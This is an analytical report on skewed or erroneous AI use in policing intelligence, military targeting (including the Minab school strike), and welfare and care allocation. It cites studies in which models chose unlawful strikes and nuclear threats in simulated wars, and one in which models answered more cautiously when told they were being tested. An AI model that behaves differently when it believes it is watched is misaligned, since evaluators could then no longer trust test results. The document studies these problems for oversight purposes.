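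In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer. It says the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban. This does not fit the date of the original decision, but the report may have helped to keep the ban in place when the group reconsidered it.

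The inspectorate's full report, published in September, recommends that chief constables introduce thorough quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). New guidance for safety advisory groups should tell members to declare any use of AI and have a person verify the results. West Midlands Police has gone further and barred AI from similar intelligence work. Police Professional does not report that the inspectorate recommended a ban, and a ban would not address the confirmation bias that Cooke identified.

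### Does review catch these errors?

Intelligence agencies have more formal checks than a police force preparing for a football match. US agencies must regularly evaluate samples of their finished work against the directive, train their analysts in its standards every year and give them someone to report bias to. Reviewers used to these practices might well have caught the invented match, as officials caught the chatbot's error about the Chinese ship.

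However, having several people read a claim is not the same as having someone check it. The invented match passed through an email, an operational plan, a meeting of senior officers and a written report over seven weeks. A list of Maccabi's past matches would have exposed it at any point. Each reader may have assumed that an earlier one had checked, which would mean that the extra readers added little protection. (This is the human version of false corroboration.)

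The invented match was also unusually easy to find, because it was specific and anyone could look it up. A probability that is 10 points too high is much harder to catch. If analysts give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, they may still have been right, since such events should fail to happen 30% of the time. If analysts always said 70% and the true rate was 60%, an agency would need roughly 100 judgements with known outcomes before the gap was twice the typical random error in the observed rate, and it may never have that many on one country's missile programme.

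The public cases cannot show how often review works, because they leave out false claims that editors deleted from drafts and those that nobody has discovered.

### Skewed assessments before AI

Human analysts produced badly skewed assessments long before they had AI. In October 2002, US agencies stated with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. After the 2003 invasion, searchers did not find the active programmes or the stockpiles that the estimate had led them to expect.

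That estimate had several of the problems described above. Its claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up his story. The analysts also did not properly explain their confidence levels. In 2004 Congress required agencies to evaluate how well their reports expressed uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. The standards agencies now apply to AI drafts are partly a response to the failures of human analysts.

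Disputes about skew continued under the new standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it was retracting or substantially revising 19 reports from the previous decade because they fell short of its standards and were not politically independent. It published three of them, dated 2015, 2020 and 2021. A presidential advisory board had picked out the reports, whose subjects included LGBT activists and access to contraception. The retractions do not show whether the original reports or the later review was skewed. If the reports were skewed, the agency's ordinary checks had missed it for years.

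This history weakens any argument that compares AI with an ideal analyst. An agency deciding whether to use a model should compare it with its existing staff and procedures, which AI might sometimes improve on. West Midlands Police had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of its claims about Amsterdam. If someone had used an AI tool to compare the draft with those reports, it might have found the contradictions.

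But the Iraq estimate also recorded a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which disagreed with the other agencies about Iraq's nuclear programme. The dissent did not prevail, but it gave readers a reason to question the majority's view. If every agency drafted its analysis with the same model, there might be fewer disagreements to record, and policymakers could mistake the agencies' agreement for independent confirmation.

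A model is easier to test than a person. An agency could give a model the same file hundreds of times, changing only the name of the country, and see whether its assessment changed, whereas an analyst would remember the file after the first reading. The test would still miss a skew on any subject the testers did not think to vary.

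## Operational plans and commanders' judgement

A military plan sets out what to do about the situation an intelligence assessment describes. Before developing courses of action, a commander's staff lists the facts it has and the assumptions it must make. For each course of action, officers work out which units would take part, what supplies they would need and how the enemy might respond. They then compare the courses of action on criteria such as speed and danger to troops and civilians. After the commander chooses one and units carry out the orders, the staff receives reports on the results and starts planning again.

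*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) connects this cycle to the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd developed to explain air combat in the Korean War. US doctrine often treats completing the loop faster and more accurately than the enemy as the key to success, which is one reason armed forces want AI. Drinkall distinguishes software that only gathers and displays information from software that also suggests what to do, such as Thunderforge and Maven.

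US forces relied heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use.

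### Facts, options and rankings

A skew in an AI planning system can affect which facts the staff sees, which options it considers and how those options rank. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by a northern or a southern bridge, and the southern route is wooded. If the software regularly misses air defences hidden in forests, the southern route will look safer than it is. If the staff then tests the crossing in a simulation that takes the enemy's positions from the same software, the southern route will look safe there too.

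If the facts are right but the software never lists waiting as an option, a commander could end up comparing two bridges when it may be best to cross three days later. An officer who checked every fact and score on the list would find nothing wrong.

Rankings often come from a weighted score. Here the staff rates each crossing from 1 to 10 on three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Northern bridge | Southern bridge |
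|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety of troops | 0.3 | 6 | 8 |
| Ease of supply | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The southern bridge scores slightly higher. If the software consistently rated the faster plan one point too high on both safety and supply, the northern bridge would score 7.1 and rank first. The commander would lose 0.4 points by following that ranking. In general, if no plan's total is wrong by more than d points, the top-ranked plan can be at most 2d points worse than the best plan on the list. A small skew in scoring can therefore change only close decisions, and the loss from each is limited, but over many operations the same skew would keep pushing commanders towards faster plans.

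No such limit applies to an option that is missing from the list. Waiting three days might have scored 9. Officers can check a ranking by scoring the plans themselves, but they will notice a missing option only if somebody thinks of it independently.

### Supply and maintenance forecasts

Supply forecasts help determine which plans are possible. If software wrongly predicts that an armoured unit would run out of fuel, the staff may drop a plan before the commander sees it. A skewed forecast can also gradually reduce the reserves that later plans depend on.

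In another invented example, a brigade fires 500 shells a day, but the software forecasts 490 and the depot delivers that number. The brigade makes up the difference from a reserve of 3,000. After 60 days, the reserve is down to 2,400. Heavy fighting then triples the rate of fire to 1,500 a day and cuts the supply road. The full reserve would have lasted 48 hours, but the reduced one lasts about 38.

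This happens only if nobody corrects the shortfall. If the brigade counted its shells each week and the depot topped up the reserve, the brigade would never be more than 70 shells short, even if nobody discovered that the software was skewed.

Maintenance software may estimate how long a part will last, so that mechanics can replace it before it breaks. Suppose a fleet of 40 helicopters needs 25 hours of repair for every 100 hours that an aircraft is ready to fly. On average, 100/125 of the fleet, or 32 helicopters, will be ready. If the software overestimates how long parts will last, more will break in service. If repair time rises to 30 hours as a result, 100/130 of the fleet, or about 31 helicopters, will be ready. Bad weather or a shortage of mechanics could easily explain the loss of one helicopter. If the software underestimates how long parts will last, mechanics will replace them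 too early and might run out of spares.

Hershkovitz's examples of attacks that misdirect supplies or delay maintenance are hypothetical. Logistics forecasts are also easier to check than intelligence assessments, because soldiers can count shells and mechanics can see when a part has failed. A consistent bias in the forecasts should show up in ordinary records within months. But the most important forecasts are for a major war, and peacetime records are little help in predicting how many shells or engines such a war would use.

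### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike is the most serious known case in which AI may have contributed to a wrong targeting decision, but it does not fully match the categories of corruption described earlier.

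Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), while KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* gives state media's figures as at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, put the toll at 165 or more civilians. The Minab prosecutor's final count is 156, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). It consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. (Many reports describe a girls' school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the pupils.)

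The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Washington Post's analysis of satellite images found that walls had separated the school from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the US military's target database, still listed the site as military. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the DIA's outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike.

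In 2019 an analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times after it was first listed, but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

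The platform commanders used to develop targets also contained more general alerts to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which cites CNN's reporting. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed these alerts. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of them said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

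The known cause was therefore a stale record, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone had poisoned a model or planted the entry. But stale entries still skew a target database in one direction. Every site on a target list is there because someone once judged it to be military, so an out-of-date entry can only make a civilian place look like a target. The skew grows each year that nobody updates the list.

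AI's contribution is less clear. The Washington Post reported that before the war Maven generated suggested targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, but the newspaper's sources did not establish whether the school was among them. A former senior defence official said it would be surprising if the building had not been on an older list. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described the early speculation about AI as wrong.

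In September, however, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation had named overreliance on AI as one of several causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the findings. With Maven, staff built and checked target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

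Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

These accounts can all be true. People entered the record, failed to correct it and approved the strike, and some of them may have relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. That would be an error of omission, and Maven could then have contributed to the strike without producing any false output.

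The Pentagon has not released the report that might settle the question. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect it before the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor (2026) wrote in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unreleased. Almost everything known about the decision therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom work for organisations that share the blame.

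The law of war requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to check their targets, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to do so. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

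### How models choose in simulated wars

Even with accurate records, a model might favour some military options over others. Researchers have tested for such leanings by giving commercial models decisions in invented wars. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 for each of three models. Six imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, took up to three actions each per turn for 14 turns. They chose from a menu of 30 actions that ranged from sending messages to bombing hospitals. To estimate the harm from each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target, Drinkall averaged the civilian casualties in three real attacks. (Dual-use targets, such as power stations, serve both civilians and armed forces.)

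| Measure | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About 33% | 17% |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Estimated casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

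All three models sometimes chose targets that the law of war forbids, and the strikes they chose became more harmful as the conflict went on. A single-question test would have missed that increase. The margins of error are wide, and only LLaMA and Gemini showed a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian targets struck.

Five of the 30 types of action available to the models were strikes on civilian targets. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could take 252 actions, so random choices would have produced about 42 such strikes per simulation. By that measure, even LLaMA mostly avoided them. A real staff would not offer its commander a refugee camp as a target. Every target in the simulation had an accurate label, whereas the database entry for Minab described a school as a military site, so a model that always refused to attack schools could still have recommended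 that strike.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nuclear policy. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each model the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced.

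In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. They chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE, from China's Baidu) to 23% (GLM, from China's Z.ai) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers. Jensen and colleagues warn that a tool that regularly lists nuclear threats among its options could still make them seem more normal.

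The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek's high rate of nuclear recommendations came largely from this variation, since 78% of them were for prompts on which its answers were mixed. Gemini, however, was the most consistent model in the crisis scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

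The models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a skew, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the same advice would not suit all of them. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses for comparison, so they do not call the differences bias. They cite an earlier US–China wargame, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

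A model's leaning on one subject did not reliably predict its leaning on another. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The list of options also affected the results. On arms control, the original list offered only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers repeated some of the questions with a "none of the above" option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Software that gives a commander a similarly limited list could hide a compromise that the model would have recommended.

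*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that telling models they are being tested can change their answers. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

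That sentence lowered the average rating of willingness to go to war from 20.72 to 7.29. Every model's rating fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.83 to 0.06. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, whereas with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because success and public support mattered less, rather than because civilian deaths clearly mattered more.

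The result does not prove that the models were deceiving anyone, and real tests may not be so explicit. But if an agency tells a model that its values are being tested, the model could behave more cautiously in the test than in use. As with dormant corruption, the behaviour would depend on a condition that differs between testing and service, though nobody would need to have planted it. Running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test would help reveal the difference.

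None of these experiments measured advice to a real staff. The models mostly played leaders, they chose from fixed lists of options or gave a number, and no officer questioned their reasoning. A military version would have different instructions and access to classified documents, which could make its leanings stronger or weaker. The results still matter to buyers because they show that the choice of model, the wording of a question and chance can each change the recommendation. An agency would need to test the complete system many times on the kinds of decisions its staff will make.

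### Does speed prevent errors or let them through?

The case for using AI in targeting rests partly on how badly the existing system works. The Decoder reports that in Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people for it even in 2017. Software could compare thousands of old entries with recent images and public maps, which staff don't have time to do by hand. An automatic comparison with Google Maps might have sent the Minab entry back to an analyst.

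Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and that people made every final decision. Speed has military value against a missile launcher that may move within minutes. It matters much less for a building, and the school had been separate from the base for about ten years. Planners had spent a long time preparing for a war with Iran, so they could have rechecked fixed targets before the first day.

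Critics argue that faster targeting leaves people too little time to find mistakes. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within about a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time to review each target had become "exceedingly small", and that a design flaw could have outsized effects because the software combines so much of the intelligence. In earlier experiments, people under time pressure were also somewhat more likely to change their answers after AI advice, although the experiments could not isolate the effect of time pressure.

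An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are wrong. A slow staff reviews 100 a day and catches 90% of the errors. A fast staff reviews 1,000 a day and catches only half, but software catches 80% of those that remain:

Slow: 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2 wrong strikes a day

Fast: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 wrong strikes a day

In both cases, 0.2% of proposed targets become wrong strikes, so the software has fully made up for the hurried review. But the fast staff makes ten times as many wrong strikes each day. If the enemy has only 1,000 targets, each staff will make two wrong strikes in total, though the slow staff will take ten days to do so. Speed adds to the harm if it leads commanders to strike more targets than they otherwise would.

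The war with Iran suggests that it can. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still being fought in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. Nobody can know how many targets a slower campaign would have hit, but a system that produces targets quickly makes it easier to keep striking without asking whether the strikes are working.

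The calculation also assumes that the software and the reviewers make independent mistakes. If the software uses the same outdated database as the reviewers, it will miss many of the errors they miss. An automatic check is much more useful if it draws on a separate source, such as commercial satellite images.

Armed forces could find out whether AI reduces errors overall by studying their own strikes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in whether anyone checked the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decided. DIA analysts normally review all the available imagery and intelligence in detail after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered such a review for Minab as of early July. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Centcom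 had held the findings since April, and one of Cohen's sources said that only a handful of officers could see the details, although commanders still launching strikes might have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

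## Allocating public services, care and infrastructure

Public services rarely have enough places, nurses or investigators for everyone who might need them, so many use scores to decide who comes first. An agency acts on everyone above a cut-off, which may be a fixed share, such as the highest-scoring 10% of applicants, or a fixed score. A skew against one group gives its places to other people when the share is fixed, and can also change how many people the agency helps or investigates when the cut-off is a fixed score.

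There is more evidence of harm in this field than in intelligence or military planning, because several skewed systems have been in use for years and outsiders have examined them. All of these skews came from accidents or official choices, not attacks.

### Why small skews matter near a cut-off

Suppose a home-care service scores applicants' needs on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the scores follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). The service accepts the top 10%, which puts the cut-off at 62.8. A fault then lowers every score from one small district by 1 point, a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of the district's applicants who get care becomes:

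1 − Φ(1.28 + 0.1) ≈ 8.4%

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above the average, and the cut-off is at z = 1.28. If the district has 10,000 applicants, about 835 get care instead of 1,000, so roughly one in six people who should have received care do not.

The fault affects the outcome only for applicants whose true scores are between 62.8 and 63.8, who make up less than 2% of the district's applicants. An audit that compared all the scores with the correct ones would find an average error of just 1 point.

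The effect also depends on how selective the service is:

| Share of applicants accepted | District's share after the skew | People who lose a place, per 10,000 applicants | Loss as a share of rightful recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 398 | 8% |
| 10% | 8.4% | 165 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 24 | 24% |

A generous service turns away more people because of the skew than a highly selective one does, but the selective service turns away a larger share of those it should have helped.

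If the fault instead degraded the scores by adding random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 65 people in the district would wrongly lose their places and about 75 would wrongly gain one. The district's share would hardly change, but the mistakes would matter just as much to the people affected.

The skew could be hard to notice from the service's own figures. A district with 1,000 applicants would get about 84 places instead of 100, but chance alone typically moves that number by 9 or 10, and some districts have less need than others.

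### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-measured example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find patients for high-risk care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

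The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm predicted, without using race, how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and its users treated cost as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because poverty and distrust can keep people from getting care. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

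To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The change is much larger than in the district example because the gap in health was larger.

Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validation would therefore have cleared the model. The scores were roughly right about cost but consistently too low for Black patients' needs, so whether they were skewed depends on what they were supposed to measure.

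Obermeyer and colleagues found the skew because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, data that outside researchers rarely get. They do not report when the skew began, but the algorithm was still in use across the country when they published. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Changing the algorithm's prediction target from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health reduced the measured bias by 84%.

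### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Scores can also be used to decide who comes under suspicion, in which case a high score harms the person who receives it. In the district example, raising a group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation would put 11.9% of its members above the cut-off instead of 10%, an increase of nearly a fifth.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model" to look for incorrect applications for childcare benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher risk scores. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their payments and investigated them. The model also adjusted itself as it processed cases, and the officials using it could not see why an applicant had a high score.

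The model was only one part of what went wrong. Dutch rules treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as grounds for reclaiming large sums at once. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for the anti-fraud operation, which gave them a reason to pursue weak cases. Officials often refused to tell parents what they had supposedly done wrong. Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud, and some lost their jobs or homes.

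Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to it. No public count shows how many families would have escaped investigation if the model had not used nationality. A model without that input might have selected different parents, but it would still have sent them into the same harsh system.

The scandal became public in 2018, five years after the model's introduction, and brought down the government in January 2021. Parents, lawyers, journalists, whistle-blowers and the national ombudsman had all raised concerns, but they could get little information about the model. It took investigations, such as the one the Dutch Data Protection Authority published in 2020, to establish how the authorities had used nationality. Officials had chosen the input that caused this skew, and anyone allowed to read the list of inputs could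 have spotted it, unlike the skew caused by the cost target in the American algorithm.

Compensating the victims has created another allocation problem. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, which implies a total of at least €600 million. NRC's sources said senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistake had delayed help for genuine victims. The number of people in the compensation scheme is therefore a poor measure of how many the original system harmed.

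The effects continue in late 2026. The foundation that handles most claims for additional compensation completes about 300 a month but must complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's questions to the responsible minister, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

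### Michigan's fraud system

In many cases, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) made fraud findings automatically instead of only supporting decisions by staff. Michigan introduced it for unemployment benefits in October 2013, after the recession had left the state short of money and the state auditor had criticised the unemployment agency for missing overpayments.

A major source of error was the way the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $650 a week for eight weeks, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $5,200, which averages $400 a week over 13 weeks. The system would count her as working during the five weeks for which she reported no wages.

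This error could only make honest claimants look dishonest. Averaging shifts some of a person's apparent wages from the weeks they worked to the weeks they did not, which are the weeks for which people claim benefits. The resulting skew towards finding fraud came from a rule that applied to everyone, not from training data.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff had re-examined 14,454 cases that year and reversed 47.5% of the fraud findings. Findings based on averaged wages made up 72% of those reversals. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, so some of the people it cleared may have broken the rules.

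Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for findings that claimants had not appealed:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages mean that the agency reversed about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%. Many accounts give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The rates therefore measure false findings of fraud rather than false findings of overpayment.

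The lower reversal rate for cases that reached an investigator suggests that human review helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. More than four in ten findings were reversed even when an investigator had been involved. The investigators may have accepted the averaged wages as evidence, and so checked the computer's conclusion against the computer's own data.

The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the errors came to light as claimants challenged the accusations and their lawyers found that the state could not produce evidence for them. By then the state had taken money from wages and tax refunds, and some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million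 settlement for about 3,000 of those affected.

Comparing a few dozen findings with weekly pay records probably would have revealed the skew. Testing whether MiDAS followed its instructions would not have revealed it, because a computer could have applied the averaging rule correctly every time and still produced these results.

### Summaries of care records

The cases so far involved a wrong number or finding, but language models could also affect who gets help through how they describe people. Social workers in Britain have begun using these models to summarize case notes, which can cover decades and be too long for a busy care manager to read in full.

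In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested four models on a London council's real notes about 617 older people. Rickman made a second version of each note, changing only the person's gender, and had the models summarise both versions at several lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Since the two versions described identical needs, any consistent difference between their summaries came from the models.

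Google's Gemma, a small open model released in 2024, produced summaries that understated women's needs. The summaries used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man's listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications". Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women.

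Meta's Llama 3, from the same year, showed no significant differences on any of the measures. The skew therefore depended on the model, and a council that compared the two could have avoided it. But the council would have needed to test specifically for the skew, because each of Gemma's summaries might look reasonable to a care manager who did not have the other version.

Most of the differences came from what the models left out. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 invented ones in all the summaries from the four models. Checking each summary for false statements would have missed nearly all of the skew, much as it would have missed the lost context in the summaries of company reports.

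Tools for detecting skew can be skewed themselves. Rickman considered three programs that measure how positive or negative a text is. One gave the original notes different scores when only the gender changed, and the study excluded it. An agency that relied on that program might have found skew in a sound model or missed it in a faulty one.

This was a laboratory test on real records, and no care manager used the summaries. Rickman argues that the summaries could affect how quickly someone gets help, or how much, but did not measure this. An in-person assessment might correct a misleading summary, though perhaps not completely. The study also covered only notes of 500 words or fewer and models that are now old, and Rickman does not identify any council that used Gemma for this purpose.

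### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam had the Dutch scandal in mind when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed further investigation. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as income, assets and previous benefits, and left out gender and nationality. According to *Researchworthiness* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model only advised, and several employees would look at a flagged application before anyone made a decision.

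Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested its model, which flagged any application with a score above 0.56. The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the model had not prevented the skew, because other facts can be associated with nationality.

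Whether a model is fair also depends on the measure. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

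The model was harder on non-citizens by the first three measures but harder on citizens by the last, because a flag against a citizen was more likely to be a mistake. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-citizens in these data needed investigation, compared with 47% of citizens. When two groups differ like this, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot treat them equally on every measure, so someone must decide which kind of inequality matters most. Amsterdam chose the second measure, to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly.

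The labels behind these figures may themselves have been skewed. They came from past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding who was "investigation-worthy" was subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of foreigners, some of the 60% would reflect that suspicion.

The city then reweighted the training examples, which removed most of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. In the summer of 2023 it tried the adjusted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The skew reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Women were also 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

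The model also failed at its main task, which was to help Amsterdam find more problems with fewer investigations. The number of investigations rose, and the success rate barely changed. One likely reason is that the 0.56 cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases were labelled as needing investigation, while the old process flagged about 7% of applicants. The city announced in November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

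Amsterdam's checks worked because the city had decided in advance what to measure, tested the model without consequences for applicants, and kept measuring after it had apparently fixed the problem. If it had stopped after the adjustment, it would have put a skewed model into permanent use. The city also gave Lighthouse Reports aggregated results to analyze, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases, but the pilot did not support either claim.

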